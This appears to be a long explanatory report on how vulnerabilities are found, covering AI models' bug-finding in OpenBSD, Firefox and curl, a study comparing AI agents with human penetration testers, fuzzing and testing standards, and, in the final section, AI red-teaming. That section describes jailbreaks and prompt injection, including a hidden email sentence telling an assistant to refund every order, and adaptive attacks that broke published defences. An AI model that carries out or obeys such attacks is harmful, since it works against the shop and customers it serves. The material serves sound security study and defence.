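TCP numbers the bytes that one computer sends another, and the receiver acknowledges the ranges that have arrived. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps between them. The attack works as follows:

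1. The attacker acknowledges a range with a false starting number. OpenBSD checks that the end of the range makes sense but doesn't check the start.
2. TCP's numbers are 32 bits long and return to zero after about 4.3 billion, like the hours on a clock. To decide which of two numbers comes first, OpenBSD subtracts one from the other and looks at whether the result is negative. This works if they are less than half the clock apart.
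3. The attacker's starting number is about half the clock away. OpenBSD's two comparisons now say that it comes before the gap and also after the last byte received, which should be impossible.
4. Because of the first answer, OpenBSD deletes the only gap on its list. Because of the second, it tries to attach a new gap to the one it has just deleted, and the machine crashes.

The missing check in step 1 is harmless by itself, so a reviewer who spotted it could reasonably have moved on. The flaw appears only when someone combines the missing check with the overflow in step 2 and the order in which the program updates the list.

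About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have predicted which run that would be. If each run had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it, another thousand runs would miss it about 37% of the time. The true odds may have been better, since the runs focused on different files and only some would have looked at this one.

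Anthropic says Mythos Preview found thousands of other high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities. The company couldn't describe most of them because over 99% of what the model had found was still unpatched. It hired security professionals to review 198 of the reports. They gave the same severity as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. This is good evidence that the model wasn't inventing serious flaws. But Anthropic sent the reviewers the findings it considered most severe, so their agreement is weak evidence of how well the model judges minor ones. The reviewers also weren't the software's maintainers.

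### Where 423 Firefox fixes came from

Mozilla, which does maintain the software in question, fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026. In 2025 it had typically fixed 20 to 30 a month. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* says where they came from. It divides 111 of them only into rough thirds, so three of the figures are approximate:

| Source | Bugs fixed |
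|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other AI models in the same system | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other internal techniques | about 37 |
| People outside Mozilla | 41 |

AI models therefore found at least 82% of the bugs, and probably more, since outsiders use such models too. Mozilla's staff also inspect code by hand, but Mozilla doesn't count their findings separately, so any bugs they found this way would be among the 37 from other techniques.

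Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It bases a high rating on the kind of memory error and assumes that an attacker could exploit the error with enough effort, so a high rating doesn't mean that anyone had written an exploit.

In one published example, which resembles the FFmpeg flaw, a web page containing a table with more than 65,535 rows overflows a 16-bit number that Firefox uses for the table's layout. Fuzzers had missed this flaw for years. Another example is closer to a design flaw. Firefox displays web pages in a sandboxed process, which could send any wallpaper image to the more powerful main process to open. An attacker who had taken over the sandboxed process could therefore use a flaw in the image code to reach the main process. Finding this required working out which process should trust which, as the Wisconsin team had done by hand with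 Condor.

Mozilla also learned from the agents' failures. It had earlier changed Firefox's design to block a technique that outside researchers had repeatedly used to escape the sandbox. The agents' logs showed many attempts at the same technique, all unsuccessful. A count of bugs found would leave out this evidence that the defence works.

Fuzzers had been testing Firefox for years, and people had already fixed the flaws the fuzzers found. The AI agents were new and had a backlog of old flaws to find, so the table doesn't show that they are eight or nine times as good as fuzzers. A fairer comparison would start both on the same untested code.

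### One flaw in curl, then many more

Curl had a smaller backlog. Its developers had used fuzzers and static analyzers for years, and other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in the 8 to 10 months before Mythos Preview's scan. In May 2026 the model's report on 178,000 lines of curl's code listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Epoch AI counts the other four as false positives, but Stenberg describes only three that way and calls the fourth an ordinary bug.

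Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview had been "primarily marketing". He also thought that AI tools in general were much better at finding flaws than traditional analyzers, and that the model had found less partly because the earlier tools had already removed the easier bugs.

Later events suggest that curl still had many undiscovered flaws. In June the project published a record 18 vulnerabilities with one release. On August 24, Stenberg posted that Mythos reported no more flaws and that OpenAI's Codex Security listed none. AISLE, a company that sells an AI security system, then ran its system on curl and submitted 29 reports. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, says six of its findings became officially recorded vulnerabilities. This is the company's account of its own product, but curl's team decides which reports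 count as vulnerabilities.

In October the curl project fixed 22 more vulnerabilities, including one of high severity. Stenberg (2026) notes in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that curl had published only two others of that severity since 2021. Anthropic found the new one, according to Stenberg's newsletter of November 14, 2026. So the fact that two of the best AI tools reported no flaws in August was poor evidence that curl had none left.

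### Better models or bigger budgets

The rise in reported vulnerabilities in 2026 may be partly due to more funding for searches, so it doesn't by itself show that the newest models are much better at finding flaws. Epoch AI found that 21 organizations' reported high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their software, and an older model with the same funding might have found many of the same flaws.

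AISLE offers some support for this view, claiming that even some small, openly available models can recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic had presented as Mythos Preview's best work. But showing a model a passage with a known flaw gives it a large hint. In the full program, the model would have to pick out that passage from thousands of others. A company could instead run a cheap model on every passage, but then it matters how often the model flags sound code.

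Anthropic's tests come closer to holding effort fixed. Carlini and colleagues gave each model one run on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each produced roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest categories, and Mythos Preview produced 595. Mythos Preview also gained full control of ten programs, which neither of the others managed. These results suggest that it is better at finding vulnerabilities as well as exploiting them. But a run of Mythos Preview may cost more, and two runs of a cheaper model might close some of the gap.

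Epoch AI thinks the practical gain in discovery probably lies more in fewer false positives and better judgments of severity. That would still be valuable, because people have to check what the models report.

### Ten professionals and several agents on one network

All these searches used the source code. On a live network, a tester usually has to work out what is there before attacking it. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, had people and agents attack the same live network.

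The target was a large university's computer science network, with about 8,000 machines. Ten professionals each received $2,000, a student-level account and four days of access, and worked for up to ten hours. The researchers also built ARTEMIS, an agent system in which a supervising model assigns tasks to other agents, up to eight at once in this test, and a separate module checks their findings before submission. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten counted.

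The score added up two things for each vulnerability, its technical complexity and a weight for its severity:

total score = Σ (complexity + severity weight)

The weights were 8 for a critical flaw, 5 for high, 3 for medium, 2 for low and 1 for informational. Complexity depended on how hard the flaw was to detect, *D*, and to exploit, *E*:

complexity = *D* + *E* if the tester exploited it

complexity = *D* − 0.2*E* if the tester only confirmed that it was there

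Suppose a critical flaw has *D* = 3 and *E* = 5. A tester who exploits it gets 3 + 5 + 8 = 16 points, and one who only confirms it gets 3 − 1 + 8 = 10. This difference rewards skill, but a company that only wants a list of flaws to fix might value the two reports equally. The formula also doesn't penalize false reports.

The table shows the top four people and all the agents that found anything:

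| Tester | Rank | Reports | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 2 | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Person 2 | 3 | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| Person 4 | 4 | 13 | 100% | 85.8 |
| Person 5 | 5 | 7 | 100% | 68.4 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 7 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 11 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
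| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 15 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS came second, beating nine of the ten people. Its rank doesn't depend much on the scoring formula, since it would also come second on severity alone and third on complexity alone. The person who came first had researched the network extensively before the timed test began, which may have widened their lead.

The software around the model mattered as much as the model. GPT-5 placed seventh when run in ARTEMIS, eleventh in OpenAI's Codex and last in CyAgent. The Codex run stopped after less than 20 minutes and the CyAgent run after less than two hours. Three other agent systems found nothing, two because they refused the task and one because it got stuck exploring the network.

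The version of ARTEMIS that cost $18 an hour, a figure given in the study's summary, came seventh, with 55% of its reports valid. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as the summary's $60 for a professional. Over the ten hours that counted, the $59 version cost about $66 for each valid report, compared with $87 for the professionals if they had earned $60 an hour. A member of the research team also watched the agents at all times, ready to stop them, and someone from the university's IT department monitored the network. Paying for that supervision would have made both versions of ARTEMIS more expensive than the professionals.

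### Flaws that only one side found

The ten people made 69 valid reports of 49 different vulnerabilities. Eight people found a flaw on machines running TinyPilot, a tool for controlling a computer through a web page, and six found another flaw. That leaves 55 reports of the remaining 47 flaws, so only one person reported each of at least 39 flaws.

The Good–Turing estimate used for fuzzers roughly puts the chance that the next valid report from a similar tester would be new at about 57%, because 39 of the 69 reports described something nobody else had found. The estimate treats reports as random draws, which they aren't, but the network evidently still had many more flaws to find after ten professionals had tested it. Ten hours was also a short time to test such a large target.

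ARTEMIS missed the TinyPilot flaw, which gave an attacker complete control of Windows machines. It couldn't easily use a graphical web page, so it searched online for known problems with TinyPilot, reported some minor configuration errors and moved on. Its difficulty with graphical pages also led to false reports. After trying some default passwords, it received a reply that normally means success and reported that it had logged in. But the site had sent it back to the login page, as anyone looking at the screen would have seen.

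Working without a screen helped ARTEMIS in one case. Six people found a flaw in a server's remote management page, but nobody found the same flaw in an older server. Modern browsers would not load the older server's page because its encryption was outdated, and the people gave up. Both versions of ARTEMIS used curl, set it to ignore the security warning, and broke in.

ARTEMIS also followed up leads that a person might forget. One professional noticed a vulnerable server that others reported, but never returned to it. Whenever ARTEMIS saw something promising, it immediately started another agent to investigate. But the best human testers used each flaw to get further into the network, while ARTEMIS tended to report it and look elsewhere.

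The researchers later gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed. It then found all four, though it needed the most detailed hint for one, a SQL injection flaw. Its main difficulty was therefore noticing the flaws rather than exploiting them.

The university's IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked, so the study doesn't show whether people or agents would have been better at avoiding detection. With ten people and one run of each agent, the exact ranking could easily have been different.

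### Later tests on networks and websites

The models in ARTEMIS are now old. The better version mostly used Claude Sonnet 4, which is more than a generation behind Mythos Preview. Later models have been tested on harder networks, but without human competitors.

The UK government's AI Security Institute builds simulated networks in which an agent has to complete a long chain of attacks without help. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview completed one of them, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, and that no other model tested had completed it. This shows that a 2026 model can carry a single attack through many steps, which ARTEMIS often didn't do. But the designers of a simulated network know that a route exists. A tester on a real network can't be sure of that and has to decide when to stop looking.

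Vendors make larger claims about real websites. XBOW, a company that sells an autonomous testing agent, announced in 2025 that its agent had reached first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard. The ranking is based on reports to many companies' programs, and an agent can attack far more websites at once than a person can. The ranking is evidence that the agent finds flaws that companies accept, but it doesn't show what share of any one site's flaws the agent finds, or how the agent would compare with a person given a week on the same site. XBOW also has its own benchmark for attacks on websites, but Epoch AI could not confirm further details about it with the company.

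### What a reproducible test changed

An agent's report is useful only if someone has time to read it. During 2025, the curl project received so many worthless AI-written reports that it closed its bug bounty on February 1, 2026. One report described a crash in a function that didn't exist and included an invented debugging session as proof. It probably took a minute to write, but the maintainers had to search the code to find out it was false.

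Then the reports became much better. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and that the share describing real vulnerabilities was back to its pre-flood level of 15% or 16%. Developers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they had seen the same trend. By October, invented reports were practically gone, according to Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026). Reports now often came with an input or program that reproduced the problem. Producing one had been among the hardest parts of a report, but now took "a prompt or two".

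Mozilla had a similar experience. It had earlier asked models such as GPT-4 to read risky code and list possible flaws, but false alarms made this impractical on a large scale. This changed when agents could build and run test cases, because they could then discard any suspected flaw they failed to reproduce.

A reproducible test shows that something happens, but someone still has to decide whether it matters. In November 2026, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 reports of vulnerabilities, each with a way to reproduce it. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

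| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 reports, 41 identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. The curl project had recently tightened its definition of a vulnerability, which lowered the figure. The report that was completely wrong had the issue backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

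The three false positives in May had a related cause. The model correctly described what the code did, but curl's documentation already mentions that behaviour as a limitation, so the developers had never promised otherwise. This may help explain why Anthropic's reviewers agreed with the model much more often than curl's maintainers did. An outside reviewer can confirm a serious memory error without knowing much about the project, but judging a minor flaw often requires knowing how people are supposed to use the software.

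Better reports can also take longer to check. A maintainer can dismiss a report once she knows that the function it describes doesn't exist, but Stenberg (2026) writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that a detailed and mostly correct report may need hours or even days of work. Several people often run similar tools and report the same flaw. For part of October, curl received about ten new reports a day, according to Stenberg's newsletter of October 24, 2026. At three hours each, those reports would take about 30 hours of work every day.

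Curl's developers responded by handling most of the reports in public. Projects normally keep vulnerabilities secret until they have a fix, so that attackers can't use them first. From October 26, curl asked people to post anything of low or medium severity openly, where anyone could help assess or fix it, and kept only the more serious reports private. Stenberg says in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that over 90% of recent submissions had not been serious enough to keep private. Three weeks later, eleven of the bugs in Anthropic's 45 reports were still unfixed.

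## How people and tools came to be combined

A project with a backlog like curl's gains little from another tester who reports flaws it already knows about. Companies that use several kinds of test therefore usually run the cheap, repeatable ones first and fix what they find, so human testers can spend their time on the flaws those tests miss.

### The usual order of work

For the online shop, the order might look like this:

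1. Before the developers write a new feature, such as gift cards, they and a security specialist list who might attack it and how. This is called threat modelling.
2. Whenever a programmer changes the code, a static analyzer and a set of automatic tests run within minutes.
3. A fuzzer runs continuously on the image parser and picks up each new version.
4. At least once a year, and before any major change goes live, a penetration tester attacks the whole shop, usually after a web scanner has checked it for routine flaws.
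5. Once the shop is open to the public, a bug bounty pays outsiders for anything the others missed.

*Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (Black, Guttman and Okun, 2021) gives reasons for the timing of several verification steps. Threat modelling comes early because it can reveal design flaws, and developers should repeat it when they add new capabilities. Static analysis can start as soon as there is any code because it works on small pieces of an unfinished program. Developers should fuzz software before release because attackers can run the same fuzzers afterwards.

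The bug bounty comes last partly because most outsiders can't reach the shop until it opens. The company also pays for each flaw reported, so if it skipped the scanner, it would pay outsiders for flaws it could have found itself.

Frequent tests shorten the time a flaw stays in the software. Suppose a penetration tester visits once a year and has a 50% chance of finding a given flaw each time. If the flaw is introduced on a random day, the first visit comes six months later on average, and the tester needs one more visit on average to find it, so the flaw remains for about 18 months. An automated test that runs every month, with only a 25% chance of finding the flaw each time, would find it in about three and a half months on average.

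This assumes that each run has a new chance of finding a flaw. But a static analyzer that misses a flaw on Monday will miss it again on Tuesday if nobody has changed the code or the rules, and a web scanner may never recognize the flaw in the order page, however often it runs.

Running a tool on more computers also has limits. According to Böhme and Falk's law, each doubling of the number of fuzzing machines uncovers only about as many new vulnerabilities as the one before, so at some point the next doubling costs more than hiring a person.

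### Turning one finding into many tests

Suppose the penetration tester reports that any customer can read order 1042. Black and colleagues recommend that the shop's developers add the missing check and also change their development process to prevent similar bugs, or at least find them earlier.

The simplest addition is a regression test, which repeats a known failure to check that it hasn't come back. The test here places an order from one account, requests it from another and fails if the order appears. The developers should run it on the old code first, because a test that passes there doesn't detect the flaw. It then runs on every change. If a programmer rewrites the page next year and forgets the access check, the test will fail within minutes.

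The same mistake may exist on other pages. If the repaired page uses a function called `check_owner`, a developer can add a rule to the static analyzer that flags any page that fetches a record by a number from the URL without calling `check_owner`. The rule might catch the invoice download. It would also flag the administrator's page, which is supposed to show everyone's orders, so somebody would have to list it as an exception.

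The finding can also become a harness:

```
function TestOrderPrivacy(number):
    page = request_order(number, logged_in_as = customer_A)
    if page shows an order that does not belong to customer_A:
        report a failure
```

Once the tester's finding has led someone to write down that orders are private, a computer can check that rule millions of times. A fuzzer can try every order number, along with oddities such as negative numbers and numbers with extra digits. Web scanners could already send such requests, but they had no oracle for this page, meaning no way to tell whether a response was wrong.

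These tests still cover less than the tester knows. None of them would detect a coupon that works repeatedly, and a programmer could satisfy the static rule by calling `check_owner` and ignoring the result. Black and colleagues consider making a bug impossible even better. The shop could replace the function that fetches any order by number with one that also requires the customer's identity and returns nothing if the two don't match. For the image parser, it could switch to a memory-safe programming language, which prevents most overruns automatically.

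Fixing a flaw can also help a fuzzer find the next one, since a program that crashes early never reaches the code further on. *Rise of the HaCRS* (Shoshitaishvili, Salls and colleagues, 2017) describes how an analyst found the Stagefright vulnerabilities, in the library that plays media on Android phones, by running the fuzzer AFL, fixing what it found and running it again, reaching deeper flaws each time. The library needed several patches and eventually a rewrite.

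### Untrained people helping a fuzzer

With Stagefright, a person decided what to do and the fuzzer did the searching. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues reversed these roles by building an automated system that directed the work and requested help from people. They based it on Mechanical Phish, which combines AFL with symbolic execution and had competed in DARPA's 2016 contest.

Most of the helpers came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid jobs, and needed no knowledge of programming. Each worker saw a short description of a program, logs of earlier sessions and a list of messages that the program could print but hadn't yet. The worker's job was to make the program do something new. The fuzzer then mutated the worker's input, and the system could show the results to the next worker.

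The researchers used 85 of DARPA's contest programs, each with at least one vulnerability. More than 300 workers took part, along with five computer science students.

| Who or what tested the programs | Programs crashed | Median share of code reached |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained workers | 0 | 47% |
| Workers and students | 1 | 47% |
| Fuzzer | 28 | 43% |
| Fuzzer and symbolic execution | 36 | 45% |
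| Fuzzer and people | 48 | 52% |
| Fuzzer, symbolic execution and people | 56 | 53% |

The workers reached slightly more code than the fuzzer but caused no crashes by themselves. They used the programs sensibly, which got them into new parts of the code, but sensible input rarely causes a crash. The fuzzer could cause crashes once it had a good starting point.

Adding people to the fuzzer gained 20 programs, and adding symbolic execution gained 8. Adding both gained 28, the sum of the two, which suggests that people and symbolic execution mostly helped with different programs.

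One program took pizza orders and expected the crust first, then the cheese, then the toppings. Human workers reached 52% of its code, and the automated system reached 19%. Another program stored song lyrics and rejected certain words. It had a flaw that appeared only after someone entered enough words resembling the forbidden ones. The workers took a hint from the depressing message it printed at startup and typed forbidden words, while symbolic execution produced gibberish. An hour of fuzzing found the flaw when it started from the workers' inputs, but not when it started from the automatic ones.

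The researchers paid the workers about $2,000 across all their experiments, or at most $100 for each of the 20 programs that people added to the fully automatic total. This excludes the cost of the computers and the researchers' own time. The researchers also favoured the workers by choosing programs that people could operate by typing text. Making a program crash is also not the same as exploiting it.

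Much of what the workers contributed was ordinary knowledge, such as how to order a pizza, which a current language model can also supply. The experiment therefore now supports the claim that fuzzers need meaningful starting inputs more strongly than the claim that people have to provide them.

### Two targets or a thousand

A team of testers also has to decide how to divide its time. *The Industrial Age of Hacking* compares two ways of doing this. Twelve people from US Cyber Command, in two teams of six, worked on OpenWrt, an operating system for home routers.

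A team using one strategy spent four days on two programs that accept network connections by default. A team using the other could choose from about 1,000 other OpenWrt packages. They did the minimum needed to get a fuzzer running on each package. If that looked likely to take more than about two hours, they gave up on the package and left notes for someone more experienced. The teams then swapped strategies, and afterwards the researchers ran every harness three times, for 24 hours each time.

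| Team | Strategy | Harnesses written | Unique bugs in each of the three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first week | Two targets | 8 | 3, 2, 3 |
| B, first week | Many targets | 61 | 42, 49, 40 |
| A, second week | Many targets | 42 | 31, 23, 40 |
| B, second week | Two targets | 12 | 4, 4, 4 |

The teams found about eleven times as many bugs when they had many targets. They wrote five times as many harnesses, and each harness found about twice as many bugs. The separate comparisons narrowly missed the researchers' threshold for statistical significance, but the combined result easily met it (p = 0.002).

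The researchers argue that committing to one target is a poor way to find bugs, because a thousand packages contain more bugs than two. That makes sense for someone who needs any flaw in a router, but it is less useful to the developers of the two fixed targets, who need to know about their own programs. Four days is also a short time for a deep search. Google's researchers spent a year and built their own tools to find 26 bugs in Apple's Safari browser. The two team leaders were also investigators on the study, and the researchers had favoured the broad strategy from the start, though the leaders tried not to let this affect the teams.

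The way the broad strategy divides work may be useful even to a company with only one product. Once a fuzzer is running on part of the product, people leave that part alone until the run finishes, since the fuzzer may find what they are looking for. Beginners set up the easy parts, and experts take the parts where beginners got stuck. In the weeks with two targets, the beginners soon ran out of work they could do.

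### What the rules require

Long before these experiments, Scarfone and colleagues advised organizations to combine several testing techniques, because no single one gives a complete picture of a system's security. Their 2008 guide for NIST left the choice of techniques to each organization. NIST appears not to have revised the guide since.

In May 2021 a US executive order gave NIST 60 days to recommend minimum standards for testing software, and listed penetration testing among the examples. Black and colleagues recommended eleven techniques, including static analysis, fuzzing, web scanning where it applies, and tests that run at least 80% of the program's statements. Penetration testing appears only in the background material.

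People still do the threat modelling in this minimum. It may lead them to review small, risky pieces of code by hand, typically under 100 lines, to answer questions such as "does the software require authorization when it should?" Answering that question would expose the flaw in the order page. A developer could meet the minimum without hiring a penetration tester, but the researchers weren't advising against penetration tests. They call their list a lower bar, not a guide to the most effective practices.

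The payment card standard requires scans and penetration tests separately. In *Vulnerability Management for PCI DSS*, a presentation for the PCI Security Standards Council, Young says that a penetration test complements scans but doesn't replace them. The table draws on WithPCI's reproduction of the standard's text, CompliancePoint's *PCI DSS v4.0 Vulnerability Scanning and Penetration Testing Requirements*, and *PCI DSS penetration testing* by Strike, which sells such tests.

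| Duty | Minimum frequency | Who may do it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal scan | Every 3 months | Qualified, reasonably independent staff or an outside firm |
| External scan | Every 3 months | A scanning company that the Council has approved |
| Internal and external penetration tests | Every 12 months | A qualified tester, independent of those who run the systems |
| Test of the barriers around card systems | Every 12 months, or 6 for service providers | The same |

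Companies must also repeat the penetration test after any significant change. If the shop has its annual test in January and adds gift cards in March, it shouldn't wait until the following January to test them. After companies fix the flaws a test finds, they must test again to confirm that the fixes work. Version 4.0.1 of the standard, from June 2024, was still current on July 29, 2026, according to Strike. The Council had invited comments on that version in its *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026) and had just finished collecting them.

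The European Union requires much more of its most important financial companies. Under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, they must undergo threat-led penetration tests, which imitate the attackers most likely to target them. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), a separate team first researches likely attackers, typically for about four weeks. The testers then attack the company's live systems for at least 12 weeks, and may also try to deceive its staff. The company's defenders don't know about the test, because knowing would make them more alert than usual.

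If the testers get stuck, the few insiders who know about the test can give them information or access so that they can still try the later stages of the attack. Afterwards, the testers and defenders replay the attack together so the defenders can turn what happened into new checks. *RTS (EU) 2025/1190*, a compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP, says these tests take place every three years and typically take 9 to 14 months and cost €150,000 to €500,000. At that price and frequency, they can only supplement routine testing.

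### Whether an AI agent can be the tester

None of these rules names an AI agent as an acceptable penetration tester. The card standard calls for "a qualified internal resource or qualified external third-party". As Strike explains, the standard's guidance suggests looking at the tester's certifications and previous experience, so its writers seem to have had people in mind.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025) describes AI as a tool that cannot act as an assessor. An assessor checks whether a company complies with the standard, and the penetration tester is usually someone else, so the guidelines don't settle whether an AI agent could do the penetration test.

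A company that wanted to rely on an agent alone might try the customized approach in the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024). This approach allows a company to replace a prescribed control with its own if the replacement meets the requirement's stated objective and provides at least as much security. Senior management has to approve the evidence, and the company has to repeat the risk analysis every year. The difficult part would be showing that the agent tests as thoroughly as a qualified person.

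The EU's criteria nearly rule out a team made up only of AI agents. An external team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and at least two more testers with two years each. The team must provide detailed CVs and references from five earlier assignments, and have insurance against misconduct and negligence. A company can depart from these criteria in exceptional circumstances, but it must reduce the resulting risks. The European Commission meant this exception for companies that can't find qualified testers. The criteria for the team don't forbid its members to use AI agents.

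### Flaws found and breaches prevented

The main argument for combining people and tools is that they find different flaws. On OpenMRS, hardly any flaw was found by more than one technique. This is a good reason to add another technique, but not necessarily one that involves people, since even a second static analyzer found mostly new flaws there. The better argument for including people is that only they seem able to find some serious flaws, such as the eight design flaws in Condor that both analyzers missed.

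The shop's owner wants fewer breaches, but there is very little direct evidence on that. The comparisons on Condor, OpenMRS and the university network counted flaws, not later break-ins. Fixing a flaw prevents a breach only if an attacker would otherwise have found and used it. If Anderson was right that different testers find different bugs, many of the repairs will fix flaws that the next attacker would not have found.

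Comparing the breach rates of companies with and without human testers could easily mislead. Companies that pay for human testers as well as tools are probably larger, so they attract more attackers, and they may also be better at noticing a breach. A randomized trial would avoid these problems but would have to be very large. Suppose 5% of companies that use only tools suffer a breach each year, and adding human testers lowers this to 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a one-year trial would need about 6,700 companies in each group.

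Some of the consensus is probably habit. A company covered by the card standard's testing rules has to buy an annual penetration test whether or not it is the best use of the money. The rules may also shape the tools, which is how Bau and colleagues explained why scanners missed a script that recorded keystrokes. That many companies combine people and tools is therefore weak evidence that the combination prevents breaches.

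### The 2026 dispute over testing by AI alone

AI agents have shifted the question from whether to use people or tools to how much people still need to do. Many of the claims come from companies whose products depend on the answer. XBOW sells an agent that works alone, while Strike has human experts check the results of its AI-run attacks before customers see them. Strike reports that 97% of its findings are real.

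Strike's figure describes the findings left after people have checked the results. It doesn't show how many false findings they removed, which a customer would need to know to decide whether the checking is worth paying for. It also doesn't show how many flaws the product missed.

The university network test is better evidence because people and agents attacked the same target, though its researchers had built ARTEMIS and so had a stake in the result too. ARTEMIS's high rank supports using an agent, but its false reports and the TinyPilot flaw it missed are reasons not to rely on an agent alone yet.

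The case for letting agents work alone is strongest for implementation bugs, where a crash or a working exploit can confirm a finding, but curl's maintainers still had to judge which of the reproducible reports mattered. Finding design flaws still requires someone who knows what the business intended.

Agents may change how often companies test more than whether they hire human testers. If the shop releases a new version every week, a yearly test covers only one version in 52. Testing each release for an hour with the better version of ARTEMIS, which cost $59 an hour, would come to about $3,070 a year. Two forty-hour weeks of a professional's time at $60 an hour would cost $4,800. An owner who can afford both could have the agent test the weekly changes and the professional spend the two weeks on questions such as whether members of a household should see each other's orders.

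## What this implies for claims that an AI system is robust

Suppose one of the shop's weekly releases adds an AI assistant that answers customers' emails and can issue refunds. The vendor says the assistant is robust, meaning that the model and its safeguards will withstand attempts to make it misbehave. One attack is a jailbreak, in which a user gets the model to do something its makers forbid, such as helping with a crime. Another is a prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads for another purpose, such as a sentence in a customer's email that tells the assistant to refund every order.

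Red-teaming an AI system means attacking it to find weaknesses. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that work, and vendors often cite a low rate as evidence that a system is robust. The strength of that evidence, like that of a clean scan, depends on who attacked the system and how.

| AI red-teaming | Closest software test | Main similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of known attack prompts | Web scanner | Cheap and repeatable, but finds only what is on the list |
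| A search that varies a prompt and keeps the versions an automatic grader scores highest | Fuzzer | Improves through feedback, and depends on its oracle |
| Expert red-teamers | Penetration testers | Guess what the designers assumed |
| An AI model that plans, tries and revises attacks | AI agent | Changes its approach after each result |

Fixed lists of attacks have the same weakness as scanners. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original papers. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded over 90% of the time against most of them. Meta's SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a benchmark's fixed attacks, and adapted attacks raised it to 96%. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, with no added defence, resisted all the fixed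 attacks but only a quarter of the adapted ones.

Newer models show the same pattern. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tests three Anthropic models and finds that fixed ways of disguising a harmful request hardly ever worked, but attacks that adjusted to the model's replies still worked, usually within one or two revisions.

### People and a search algorithm against the same defences

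Nasr and colleagues also compared people with an automated search. In the search, one language model proposed variations on an attack, another scored them from 1 to 10, and the best became the starting point for further variations. The people were competing online for $20,000 in prizes. Both the people and the search attempted the same 29 scenarios, each combining a model, a defence and a task.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken |
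|---|---|
| All the participants together | 100% |
| Best participant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| One run of the search, with up to 800 attempts per scenario | 69% |
| The other two participants who tried all 29 | Less than 69% |

Comparing a crowd with one run of a program favours the crowd, as it did with the students and scanners on WackoPicko. The search did about as well as a strong individual competitor. Nasr and colleagues expect that several runs would have found more, because results varied a lot between runs. Longer runs would probably have helped less, since the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 attempts.

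The competition also shows that success rates can be misleading. In one challenge, 9.3% of the attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without a filter and 23.8% succeeded with one. A filter that blocks suspicious text is unlikely to make attacks easier. It is more likely that different people attacked the two versions, or that attackers reused attacks that had already worked.

An attacker's success on exercises can also be a poor predictor of its success on real defences. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) had AI agents attack defences for image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. The agents had to alter pictures slightly so that the classifier's accuracy fell below half its normal level. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of 24 defences rewritten as teaching exercises, but only 13% of 51 defences in their original research code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke fewer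 of the exercises (54%) but more of the defences in research code (21%). No model broke any of the 16 defences that used an old version of a software library, because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in it.

These models and their percentages are long out of date, but the reversal is still a reason not to choose an AI attacker by its score on tidy exercises. Juliet's short programs were similarly a poor guide to how well static analyzers do on real software.

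### The attackers of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI described GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack other models. The attacker earned a reward when it made a defending model misbehave (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). The defenders, which were training at the same time, earned one for resisting and finishing their original task. As each side improved, the other had to improve too. The attacker could also try drafts on a defender before submitting its final attack.

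The researchers tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a large public competition run by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 2026). In the competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded at least once against each. Success rates ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

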